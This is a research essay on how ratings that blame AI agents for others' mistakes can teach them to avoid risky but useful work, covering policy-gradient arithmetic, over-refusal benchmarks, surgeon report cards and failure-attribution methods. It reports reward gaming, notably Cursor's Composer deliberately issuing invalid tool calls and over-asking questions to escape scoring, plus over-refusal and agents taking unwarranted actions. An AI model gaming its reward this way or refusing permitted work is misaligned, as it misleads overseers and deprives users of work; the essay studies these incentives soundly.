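A reviewer completes each step before seeing the next and can't go back, because employers in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game seemed to give more weight to a worker's effort when they hadn't yet seen the roll. The reviewer also names the best option before learning what the agent did, because asking about good decision-making in general had no clear effect. Someone who lost money in the outage already knows the result, so they fill in only the last step.

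Only the score in step 2 trains the agent's decisions. The answers in step 4 help the developer estimate what outages cost and what fixes are worth. If a reviewer answers "can't tell" in steps 1 to 3, somebody investigates the case before anyone uses the rating. In this example, the agent should lose some points even though the colleague made the mistake, because checking first was worth 9 on average and shipping unchecked was worth 7.

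| Step | What the rater sees | What the rater answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent knew | The user asked for the fix to go live. One release in ten on this site runs into a bad setting. The agent could read the configuration, and checking it takes ten minutes. | What was the best option: ship now, check and then ship, hold back, or can't tell? |
| 2. What the agent chose | It shipped without checking. (Source: deployment log) | How good was this choice, from 1 to 5, or can't tell? |
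| 3. What others did | At 14:02, a colleague entered a bad setting, which had no effect until the next release loaded it. (Source: configuration history) | Would the site have gone down without the release: yes, no, or can't tell? |
| 4. The result | The release went out at 14:30. It fixed the bug, but the site was down for 40 minutes. | How much harm did the outage do, and how much was the fix worth, each from 1 to 5? |

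## Whether misplaced blame teaches agents to avoid helpful but risky actions

Users sometimes blame an AI for harm that somebody else caused, but this doesn't always change what the agent learns. If an agent loses points for an outage whatever it does, doing less won't prevent the loss, so training doesn't encourage the agent to do less. The agent can score better by doing less when it loses points only for outages that follow its own actions.

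### Blame that cancels out

Many methods for training language models use a policy gradient. The agent tries actions, and the algorithm makes each one more or less likely in proportion to the score that followed. The average adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - C)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

Here R is the reward for the agent's own work, and C is a penalty for harm that someone else caused. The agent takes action a with probability π_θ(a), where θ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The last term, ∇_θ log π_θ(a), is the direction to change θ to make action a more likely.

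Suppose C doesn't depend on a, so the penalty is just as likely and just as large whichever action the agent takes. Its contribution to the average adjustment is then

$$-\mathbb{E}[C]\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = -\mathbb{E}[C]\;\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = -\mathbb{E}[C]\;\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the penalty, which is the same for every action, has no net effect on them.

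They cancel only on average, though. Take variant A, where the outage happens whether or not the agent ships, with a 20% chance of an outage and an agent that ships half the time. The algorithm subtracts the average result, which is −1, and multiplies what is left by ½ if the agent shipped and by −½ if it held back. This gives the push towards shipping from each run:

| What happened | Share of runs | Result | Push towards shipping |
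|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped, no outage | 40% | +10 | +5.5 |
| Shipped, outage | 10% | −20 | −9.5 |
| Held back, no outage | 40% | 0 | −0.5 |
| Held back, outage | 10% | −30 | +14.5 |

The average push is +2.5, the same as it would be without outages. But without outages every run would give +2.5, while here half the runs push the wrong way and the standard deviation is 6. The algorithm needs about 23 runs to reduce the noise in its average to half the size of the signal. Misplaced blame of this kind makes training slower and more expensive, but it doesn't teach the agent to avoid the action.

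### Blame that only follows action

Now suppose the user penalizes the outage only if the agent shipped. Shipping then scores 10 − 30*q* on average, where *q* is the chance of an outage, and not shipping scores 0. The agent learns not to ship when *q* is above 1/3, although in variant A shipping leaves the user 10 better off at any *q*.

These are the correct scores for variant B, where the colleague's bad setting does harm only if the agent ships. An agent trained this way learns to treat every outage as one it could have prevented by doing nothing.

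Users could easily end up rating this way, because when the agent has shipped its work and the site is down, they have something to rate. If the agent declines the job and the site goes down an hour later, the user may never connect the two, or may not rate the agent at all.

In practice, some of the blame might still fall on an agent that held back. If the user penalizes it by a fraction *w* of the full amount, shipping's lead is

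$$10 - 30q\,(1 - w)$$

With *w* at one half, the agent starts declining to act when *q* passes two in three. With *w* at two thirds or more, it never declines. So a developer can prevent avoidance without perfectly fair ratings, as long as users blame an idle agent nearly as much as an active one.

Shavell's work on activity levels suggests that under-rewarding the fix has the opposite effect. If the fix adds only 2 to the rating and the agent can be blamed only for shipping it, the agent starts declining to ship once the risk reaches one in fifteen.

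### What pairwise choices hide

The switch comes at a different point if the algorithm learns from pairwise choices. Suppose a rater compares a run in which the agent shipped with one in which it held back, always picks the one with the better result, and blames only the agent that shipped. Shipping wins whenever there is no outage, which is a fraction 1 − *q* of the time. If the algorithm learns one score for shipping and one for holding back, the Bradley–Terry model sets the gap between them at

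$$R_{\text{ship}} - R_{\text{hold}} = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The gap turns negative when *q* passes one half.

| Chance of an outage | Shipping's lead, outage always penalized | Shipping's lead, outage penalized only after shipping | Comparisons that shipping wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10 | +7 | 90% |
| 40% | +10 | −2 | 60% |
| 60% | +10 | −8 | 40% |

The switch comes later because a choice doesn't show how much better one run was, as in Knox and colleagues' counterexample. If raters sometimes made mistakes, but fewer when the difference was large, the switch would come somewhere between one in three and one in two.

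This insensitivity to the size of a loss protects the agent from some undeserved blame in variant A, but in variant B it can lead the agent to ship when it should hold back, which becomes dangerous when losses are rarer and larger. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of wiping a database, for a loss of 3,000. The release loses 20 on average, but it wins 99% of comparisons, so the learned gap is 4.6 in its favor. The gap would be the same if the 1% risk were a loss of 30. Switching from star ratings to pairwise choices to make an agent less timid could therefore make it reckless about disasters.

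### Learning too little after bad luck

So far, the agent has kept collecting evidence about shipping whatever the outcome, but agents and people often stop after a bad one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the result the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats what worked and drops what didn't will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. It discovers when it has overrated an option because it keeps trying it, but it stops trying options it underrates, so those mistakes remain.

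Consider an agent that keeps shipping as long as the average result of its releases so far is at least 0, and stops for good if the average falls below that. Each release scores +10 if all goes well and −20 if there is an outage. The probability that the agent eventually stops is

$$\frac{2q}{1-q} \qquad \text{for } q \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The share of agents that stop shipping is 22% when the chance of an outage is 10%, 50% when it is 20%, and 86% when it is 30%, although shipping is worthwhile in all three cases. Many of these agents stop after a single early outage, and nothing that happens afterwards can correct them.

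This can happen even if the learner doesn't give up completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that averages come out too low whenever a learner takes fewer samples of an option after a bad start. In one example, an option has a mean value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above 0, but only once more if they didn't. Its final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59% of such learners underestimate the option. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so it is −0.71 when the standard deviation is 5. Other people's mistakes make an agent's results more variable, so they can increase this underestimation even if nobody is biased against the agent.

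Reasoning perfectly from the evidence solves only part of the problem. Denrell shows that when Bayesian learners give each piece of evidence its proper weight, the average of their estimates is correct. But in his main example, most of them still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by more.

Denrell also notes that the bias disappears as samples accumulate. Developers train agents on far more runs than a person could live through, so one unlucky outage is unlikely to cause permanent avoidance. Policy gradients still have a milder version of the problem. In the example above, the average push towards shipping is 10*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the agent ships. The push is 2.5 when the agent ships half the time and about 0.1 when it ships once in a hundred. If a bad stretch of training has made an agent that timid, it starts to recover about 25 times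 more slowly than one that ships half the time, even after the blame has stopped.

Denrell and March found that learners who adapt more slowly, or remember less reliably, take on more risky and new activities, but also stay longer with options that really are bad. A developer who makes an agent keep shipping so that it learns will likewise cause some outages that a more cautious agent would have prevented. Those outages do little harm in a sandbox, but on a customer's website they harm the customer.

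A user who stops letting an agent handle software releases after one outage also won't find out how rare such outages are. Similarly, Denrell observes that shoppers avoid products with poor reviews, so those products get few new reviews and the poor reviews persist.

### Composer's clarifying questions

The clearest example from a working product is Cursor's Composer, which learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Questions are often useful, and Jackson and colleagues wanted some, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice, however often Composer did it. Editing rates would have fallen "precipitously" without intervention. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, and the behaviour then stabilized.

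Composer also learned to make invalid tool calls, such as badly formed commands, on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally threw away any training example that contained an invalid call, so these failures didn't count. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and scoring them as bad.

In both cases, Composer lost points for trying and failing but none for avoiding being scored, which gave it an incentive to avoid risky edits. The cases show that a production model can find such a loophole during ordinary training and exploit it enough to alarm its developer, but not that misplaced blame created the loophole. Cursor doesn't break down why edits scored badly, and many of the risky edits may simply have been bad. Some of the blame could have been misplaced, though nobody outside the company can tell how much. One measure Cursor uses to compare versions is whether an edit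 persists in the codebase, and a colleague can overwrite a good edit.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) suggests another way that outside failures could teach an agent to give up. Composer 2 makes several attempts at each task, and the training algorithm compares them. GRPO, the standard version of this method, also divides the differences by their standard deviation. Cursor leaves out that step because it magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct.

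Suppose a payment service is down and all four attempts at a task fail. Their scores then differ only by a small length penalty, which Cursor uses to keep its model quick. If the penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the attempt that gave up soonest scores +1.3 after division by the group's standard deviation. In a group where two attempts succeed and two fail, ignoring length, each success scores only +1. The algorithm would therefore reward giving up quickly more than succeeding. Giving up quickly is sensible if the agent can see that the service is down, but if it can't, it may learn to give up on hard tasks too. The outage affects every attempt equally, as in the harmless case at the start, but here the scaling magnifies the small differences in length penalty and so rewards the agent for doing less.

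### Raters who rewarded evasion

Chatbots learned something similar several years earlier. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses. A refusal was rarely the more harmful one, so refusing was an easy way to score well. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of prompts that tested helpfulness.

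Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the same earlier work more bluntly in *Constitutional AI*. The assistant from that work often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests.

This history partly resembles blame for third-party harm. Bai and colleagues count a response as harmful if it helps a user do something harmful, so an assistant could lose points for what somebody else might do with its answer. An assistant that says nothing useful can't lose points that way. But the raters were judging the text, not blaming the assistant for an event it hadn't caused, and much of what they marked down was bad in itself.

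Developers have since corrected the incentive in several ways. Bai and colleagues told later raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The rating guidance in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) scores a refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a next step or tries to reduce the harm. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a model whose reward came from AI feedback without helpfulness data grew evasive after about 250 training steps, while one trained with such data did not. The researchers suspect the missing data was the main reason.

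Lambert argues that it is inaccurate to blame RLHF itself for over-refusal, the refusal of acceptable requests. He attributes it to the developers' data guidelines and the balance they chose between safety and usefulness. That fits the mathematics, in which the same algorithm teaches the agent to ship or decline depending on what counts toward the ratings.

### How timid agents are now

Over-refusal is still a problem, including in agents. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built sets of matching tasks that use the same tools and workflow. One task in each set looks risky but is permitted, and another looks routine but requires something forbidden. A good agent should finish the first and refuse the second.

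| Model | Finished risky-looking but permitted tasks | Handled routine-looking but forbidden tasks safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Some of the unfinished tasks were probably too hard for the model. But the uncensored version of Qwen finished more than twice as many as the ordinary one, so unwillingness must account for much of the shortfall. The software around a model also affects how many tasks it finishes. GPT-5.5 finished 28.1% of the permitted tasks in Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which directs the agent to keep using its tools until the job is done.

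The trade-off between completing permitted tasks and blocking forbidden ones doesn't have to be as steep as it appears in the table. Yang and colleagues trained a small module that reviews an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned so far. Across ten systems, it raised the completion of permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and the blocking of forbidden ones by 5.4 points.

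In other tests, agents are too willing to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that were identical except that one contained a problem, such as a missing parameter or a failed tool, that meant the agent should stop or ask. The models averaged 80.6% on the tasks they should have done and 59.1% on those where they should have stopped or asked. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

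*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that coding agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases where the bug they were sent to fix was already gone. Telling them to fix the code or leave it alone reduced the needless edits, but the agents then left alone code that still needed work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited such code in only 18.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 6.4%.

These results all make sense if agents have learned to avoid requests that look forbidden and to carry on with everything else. Misplaced blame for outages should instead make agents wary of ordinary work wherever other people's mistakes are common, even when the request is innocent. The tests can't rule out such an effect, though, because none of them varied how often colleagues or services failed. Developers also reward agents for finishing tasks, which could hide a good deal of learned caution.

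The large differences between models also suggest that developers' choices matter more than anything inherent in rating. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7% of the time, though there were only 12 such prompts. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all the prompts, benign or not. Some refusals come from separate classifiers rather than from ratings of the model. Anthropic runs such classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and says it knows they will block some benign uses. Newer models also show no consistent trend toward more or less caution. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models, while Claude Sonnet 5 over-refuses more than its predecessor on coding tasks related to cybersecurity.

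### Surgeons who turned patients away

The closest human evidence comes from heart surgeons, because governments have published scores for them that depended heavily on how sick their patients already were, which the surgeons didn't cause. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were. Patients whom a surgeon turned away weren't counted in that surgeon's figures.

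Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even with the adjustment:

- Surgeons know things about a patient that the database doesn't record.
- A weak surgeon can pass for a good one by operating on healthy patients, who do well with almost anyone.
- A few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, and a few lucky survivals don't improve it by as much.

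The first reason applies well to AI agents. An agent that reads a company's messy logs may be able to tell that its colleagues make mistakes, while the developer's records show only an ordinary website. The last reason applies less well, because an agent trained to raise its average score has no reputation to protect.

To test for avoidance, Dranove and colleagues compared older patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. They followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons turning patients away wouldn't change who was in the sample. After the report cards came in, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% healthier, measured by their earlier use of hospitals, than the trend elsewhere predicted, but heart attack patients as a whole were not. Surgeons did more bypass operations,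 but all of the increase went to healthier patients.

Among sicker patients, the rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also increased. Deaths among these patients rose in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in another. Hospital spending also rose. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run.

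Surgeons have said much the same in surveys. Dranove and colleagues cite one in which 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of report cards. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, cite another that asked New York surgeons about two patients at equal risk. One needed a bypass, which counted towards published scores, and the other needed an emergency repair of the aorta, which didn't. In that survey, 66% said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. The comparison is useful because the risk is the same for both patients and only whether a bad result counts is different.

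Supporters of report cards point to New York's risk-adjusted death rate. Leivaditis and colleagues report that it fell by 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, and that both good and bad providers improved. They judge that public reporting has brought modest but meaningful benefits overall.

The scores could have improved because the patients changed, as the results from Dranove and colleagues suggest. Among patients who had surgery, they too found that deaths fell, by about one percentage point compared with other states, but deaths didn't fall among all heart attack patients. This doesn't prove that surgeons got no better, and Dranove and colleagues warn that benefits might take longer to appear than their data covered. They also found that very sick patients more often went to teaching hospitals, which was a real gain. A developer could see a similar split, with an agent's average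 rating rising while the users it turns away become worse off.

### Adjusting for risk

Risk adjustment compares each result with what anyone could have expected in that case. For the coding agent, the developer would estimate the chance of an outage on each site, call it *q̂*, and add back the expected penalty. If users blame only an agent that ships, shipping in variant A then scores on average

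$$10 - 30q + 30\hat{q} = 10 - 30\,(q - \hat{q})$$

With a correct estimate, shipping regains its full lead of 10. If the developer estimates a 10% chance when the true chance is 50%, shipping scores −2, and the agent learns to turn down work on the worst-run sites. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* describes the same failure in medicine: if a risk model underestimates the danger in high-risk cases, a cardiologist who accepts them looks incompetent and has good reason to stop. Refusals can do the most damage in emergencies, and the paper also reports that EuroSCORE II, a widely used model for heart surgery, performed poorly for emergency operations.

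The adjustment can also remove too much blame. In variant B at a 50% chance of error, shipping loses 5 on average, but the full adjustment raises its score to +10. The developer should add back only the risk that would have remained if the agent had not shipped, which is all of it in variant A and none of it in variant B. Difference rewards make the same correction for each run individually.

Some medical authorities have instead excluded certain cases from published death rates. Leivaditis and colleagues say that surgeons and hospitals became less risk-averse where the rates left out heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. Risk aversion may harm these patients. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that patients in shock received mechanical heart support less often in states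 with public reporting, and that more of them died in hospital, although the difference in deaths wasn't significant among those who had also had a heart attack.

Removing cases is safe only if the party being scored can't cause the condition that gets a case removed. Surgeons don't put patients into shock to improve their figures, but Composer did break its own tool calls. A developer could reasonably discard runs in which the hosting company's records show a failure, but discarding every run that the agent reports as blocked would encourage the agent to make false reports.

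Dranove and colleagues propose publishing results for all patients with an illness, not only those who had an operation. A hospital then couldn't improve its figures by declining to operate, because the patient would still count. This is the harmless case from the start of the section, in which the agent is penalized whether or not it acts. California and Wisconsin had reports of this kind, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of avoidance there, but those reports used cruder data and may have had little influence. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to score the jobs it declines as well as those it accepts.

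### An experiment that would settle it

None of this evidence comes from an agent that trained on ratings containing a known amount of misplaced blame. Such an experiment is feasible in a sandbox. The researchers would start with several copies of one model and give them the same release tasks, in which a simulated colleague sometimes takes the site down whatever the agent does. Only the ratings would differ:

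| Group | How the outage affects the rating | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No blame | It doesn't | Ships |
| Constant blame | It lowers the rating whether or not the agent shipped | Ships, but learns more slowly |
| Blame for acting | It lowers the rating only if the agent shipped | Declines when outages are common |
| Real users | People rate the run as they see fit | Unknown |

The chance of an outage should range from well below one in three to well above one in two, because the predicted switching point differs between star ratings and pairwise choices. The researchers should repeat each condition with several training runs, since an early unlucky streak could make one agent timid. They should also count clarifying questions, requests for approval and half-finished jobs, because Composer's avoidance looked like diligence.

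The mathematics largely determines what the first three groups should do on the tasks they train on, but nobody knows whether the caution would spread beyond those tasks. After training, each agent should work on well-run sites where outages are rare, and on unrelated jobs such as booking travel. If the agents blamed for acting hold back there too, misplaced blame does far more damage than the threshold of one in three implies. Some tasks should also resemble variant B and include a visible warning of a bad setting, to check that agents given a remedy for timidity haven't learned to ignore real danger.

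The group rated by real users would show how large the problem is in practice, but developers could estimate part of this without training any agents. They could show people the same outage after an agent shipped and after it declined, collect star ratings for both, and calculate *w*, the blame an agent gets after declining as a fraction of the blame it gets after shipping. If *w* is close to 1, users blame agents unfairly but don't teach them to avoid work. If *w* is close to 0, each bad rating for an outage that a colleague caused makes the agent slightly more likely to decline the next job.

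## Whether the cause of a failed task can be identified reliably

A developer who wants to excuse an agent for others' mistakes has to find out which failures those mistakes caused. Researchers have tried to do this for customer-service conversations, where the customer may be at fault, and for jobs shared by a team of agents, where a teammate may be. The best methods do much better than guessing, but they often disagree with experts, who often disagree with one another.

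### Blaming the customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers of an online shop. Each participant read a short role, such as a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, then chatted with an agent built on GPT-4o. A conversation succeeded only if the shop's database ended in exactly the right state and the agent gave the customer all the information the task required. The agent succeeded 45% of the time with American participants.

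The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, played by a language model, and decided who had caused each failure:

| Cause of the failure | Human customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Something else | 2.2% | 8.9% |

If a developer penalized this agent for every failure with a human customer, more than 60% of the penalties would be for someone else's mistake. But GPT-4o is an old model, and with only 45 conversations, the true share caused by customers could be from about 48% to 75%.

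Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, got a very different answer with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. In 483 conversations with people playing customers of a shop or an airline, the agent succeeded 61% of the time, and customers caused only 21% of the failures. The researchers also calculated an adjusted success rate:

$$\text{adjusted success} = \frac{S}{S + A}$$

The adjusted success rate is calculated from the number of successes and the number of failures that the agent caused. It leaves out failures caused by the customer or by the environment, meaning the test software and its limit on conversation length. The adjustment raised the agent's success rate from 61% to 75%.

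More of that increase seems to come from the environment than from customers. Going by the published figures, the agent caused roughly half of the failures, customers a fifth, and the environment a little over a quarter. Leaving out only the failures caused by customers would have raised the success rate to about 66%. Some failures are also attributed to the environment by default. In one example, a conversation reached its length limit while the customer was still asking about prices, and the environment was blamed because neither the agent nor the customer had clearly done anything wrong.

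### Why the two studies disagree

When an agent makes fewer mistakes, its customers cause a larger share of the failures that remain. If GPT-5.2 had improved only in this way, the customers' share should have risen, but it fell from 62% to 21%. It would fall only if the newer agent also recovered from many of the customers' mistakes, for example by asking a question or checking a claim.

The puzzle is clearer when we count all conversations, including the successful ones. In the GPT-4o study, where a little over half of the conversations with people failed, the agent caused a failure in about 13% of conversations and the customer in about a third. In the GPT-5.2 study, the agent caused a failure in about 20% and the customer in about 8%. If these figures are right, the newer agent caused failures more often than GPT-4o did. Different tasks could explain some of this, but it seems more likely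 that the two teams used different criteria to decide whether a mistake was the customer's or the agent's.

The two studies labelled failures differently. Seshadri and colleagues read the conversations and could label the cause as "both". Kantharuban and Mueller had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, name one primary cause for each failure. A researcher reviewed three batches of 100 labels and changed only one in the last batch. This suggests that the model had learned the researcher's categories. It is weaker evidence that the labels were right, because the researcher saw the model's answer before judging each case.

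Two of their examples show how hard it can be to decide whether the agent or the customer caused a failure. In one, the customer is supposed to exchange some earbuds for the cheapest suitable pair in the same order. The agent offers a cheaper pair from the shop's whole catalog, and the customer picks it. This failure is labeled the agent's fault. In the other, a customer names the wrong reservation and asks for too many bags, and the agent goes along with it. This failure is labeled the customer's fault. In both cases, the customer asked for the wrong thing and the agent complied. The first agent had listed the wrong earbuds, but whether it should have known better depends on how clearly the customer had mentioned the order.

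In both studies, a customer's "error" also meant departing from a role that somebody else had written. Participants who forgot part of the role might have remembered it if they had been spending their own money. But real customers may be vaguer, because nobody has written out what they want. So neither 62% nor 21% is a safe estimate for a developer's own users.

### Simulated customers

Developers often test agents on simulated customers because they are cheap, but a simulated customer can affect the outcome as much as a real one. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept one GPT-5.5 agent unchanged and swapped only the model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 over 375 tasks, and from 0.588 to 0.886 on the retail tasks alone. A developer who changed the agent and the simulated customer at the same time could easily mistake a difference like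 this for an improvement in the agent.

Simulated customers can also make an agent's work easier. Each one had private instructions, such as to wait for the agent to ask before giving information, and customers broke these instructions in 24.4% of the successful conversations. Most often, they gave information too early. This barely changed how often the agent succeeded, but successful agents made about one fewer tool call when it happened. An adjusted success rate can overstate the agent's ability because it excludes failures that customers caused but keeps any successes that depended on their extra help.

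*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on banking tasks with a simulated customer that followed fixed rules at important points in the conversation. Two annotators read 194 conversations and found only four in which the customer did something that could have stopped even a perfect agent from succeeding. Jain and Sandhu used a version of the same tasks and found breaches in roughly 12% to 25% of conversations, depending on the simulator. The findings are compatible, since most breaches don't make a task impossible. Four in 194 is the more relevant figure for deciding which failures to excuse. Even the best agent failed about three-quarters of the banking tasks when it had to search for the information itself, so customers' mistakes can explain very few of those failures.

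Automatic checks miss some of the mistakes that simulated customers make. Jain and Sandhu used a language model to grade the customers, and for phone-support tasks they could also compare the customer's recorded actions with the required ones. The customer had skipped a required action in 54 conversations, and in 23 of these the grader had passed the customer on every point.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users and tested three existing sets of checks on them. Each set caught five or six. None caught a simulated user instructed to excuse one particular agent's errors, although that fault changed how the agents ranked. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but they designed those checks after seeing what the others missed.

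### Finding the agent at fault in a team

When a team of agents fails, the log may run to more than a hundred steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 teams. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure by looking for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

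The researchers then asked language models to find the same errors. A model either read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. At best, the models identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the step containing the mistake in 14.2%.

Methods have improved a lot since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, first work out which steps used information from which earlier ones. Their method follows errors along these links and also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating themselves. It picks up to four suspects, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have saved the job. Its step accuracy was the best of the 11 methods they compared:

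| | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step | Automatically built teams: agent | Automatically built teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One model reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Over all 184 logs, the method identifies the right agent about 69% of the time and the right step about 45% of the time. That would save a programmer a lot of searching. But if a developer used the method to assign penalties, about three in ten would go to the wrong agent and more than half to the wrong step. These results came from GPT-4o. Three newer open-weight models were worse at identifying the step, and the researchers didn't report results with the strongest models of 2026, which might do better.

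These tests also leave out the case that matters most for third-party harm, which is a failure caused by something outside the team. Every answer in Who&When is an agent and a step, so a program can't answer that a website was down. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removed runs that had failed because of infrastructure errors before labelling the rest, partly because their cause was trivial to identify. The cause may be easy to identify when a service returns an error message, but not when it returns a believable wrong number. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well a program chooses between teammates, not whether it can tell that nobody on the team was at fault.

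Blaming only the earliest decisive error can also excuse an agent too easily. Suppose the colleague in variant B is another agent on the team. It enters the bad setting at 14:02, and the coding agent ships without checking at 14:30. Correcting either mistake would have kept the site up, and the coding agent's check would have taken only ten minutes. But the coding agent gets no blame under this rule, because the colleague's mistake came first. Formal degrees of responsibility avoid this by allowing more than one cause.

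### When the experts disagree

The reliability of the experts' labels limits how reliably a program can agree with them. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 logs and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. For a newer benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), researchers measured agreement between annotators before any discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did.

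Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a failure often has no single cause. They asked three experts to mark every step that had helped cause a failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might think it was fine to start by writing code.

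This is a fair criticism of tests that accept only one answer, since they will mark some reasonable answers wrong. But the 16.2% figure probably overstates the disagreement. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a dispute over a minor slip counted as much as one over the main mistake.

In and colleagues also conclude that language models are good at this task if they make several attempts and the test compares their answers with those of all three experts. The evidence for that is mixed. The researchers scored each model's ranking of the steps, with 1 being perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.79 for automatically built teams but only 0.44 for hand-built ones. Random guesses scored 0.31 and 0.13 respectively. Combining the answers of several models raised the scores slightly. Such rankings can help a programmer decide where to look first, but one that scores 0.44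 is a weak basis for deciding which agent to penalize.

### Planting a fault

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by causing the fault themselves. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks and made one tool call go wrong in most runs. The call timed out, the tool disappeared, one of its parameters was renamed, or the tool returned a believable but wrong result.

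When the tool gave an error message, the agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a wrong result without a message, they did so only 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without a planted fault, sometimes because of real errors such as a failed login. Telling the agents to check each result did not change how many faults they noticed. An agent's own report is therefore a poor guide to failures that produce no error message. If the agent never noticed that a service had given it a wrong result, a reviewer who relies on the report has no reason to suspect the service.

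A run with a known fault may still have gone wrong for another reason. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the agents behave partly at random. When a tool disappeared, runs matched a fault-free run only 39.9% of the time. About 60% of those runs ended differently, compared with about 37% without the fault, so the missing tool accounts for only about two in five of the differences. A single log doesn't show whether the missing tool caused the difference in that run. The effects of the other three faults were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

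A developer can estimate how much harm a fault causes on average by running a task many times with and without it. Determining whether the fault caused a particular failure is much harder, and a user's one-star rating is about a single failure.

### Whether a vague request is the user's mistake

Better records won't settle every disagreement, because some are about what a good agent should do. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the high share of customer errors partly to people being ambiguous or misunderstanding things. Shi and colleagues count similar cases against the agent. In one of their banking tasks, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without saying what type of account, and many agents assume the customer means credit cards. In another, a customer falsely claims that the bank has approved all of their disputes, and many agents apply the credits without checking.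 Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to poor searching and unwarranted assumptions, and about 4% to trusting the customer too much.

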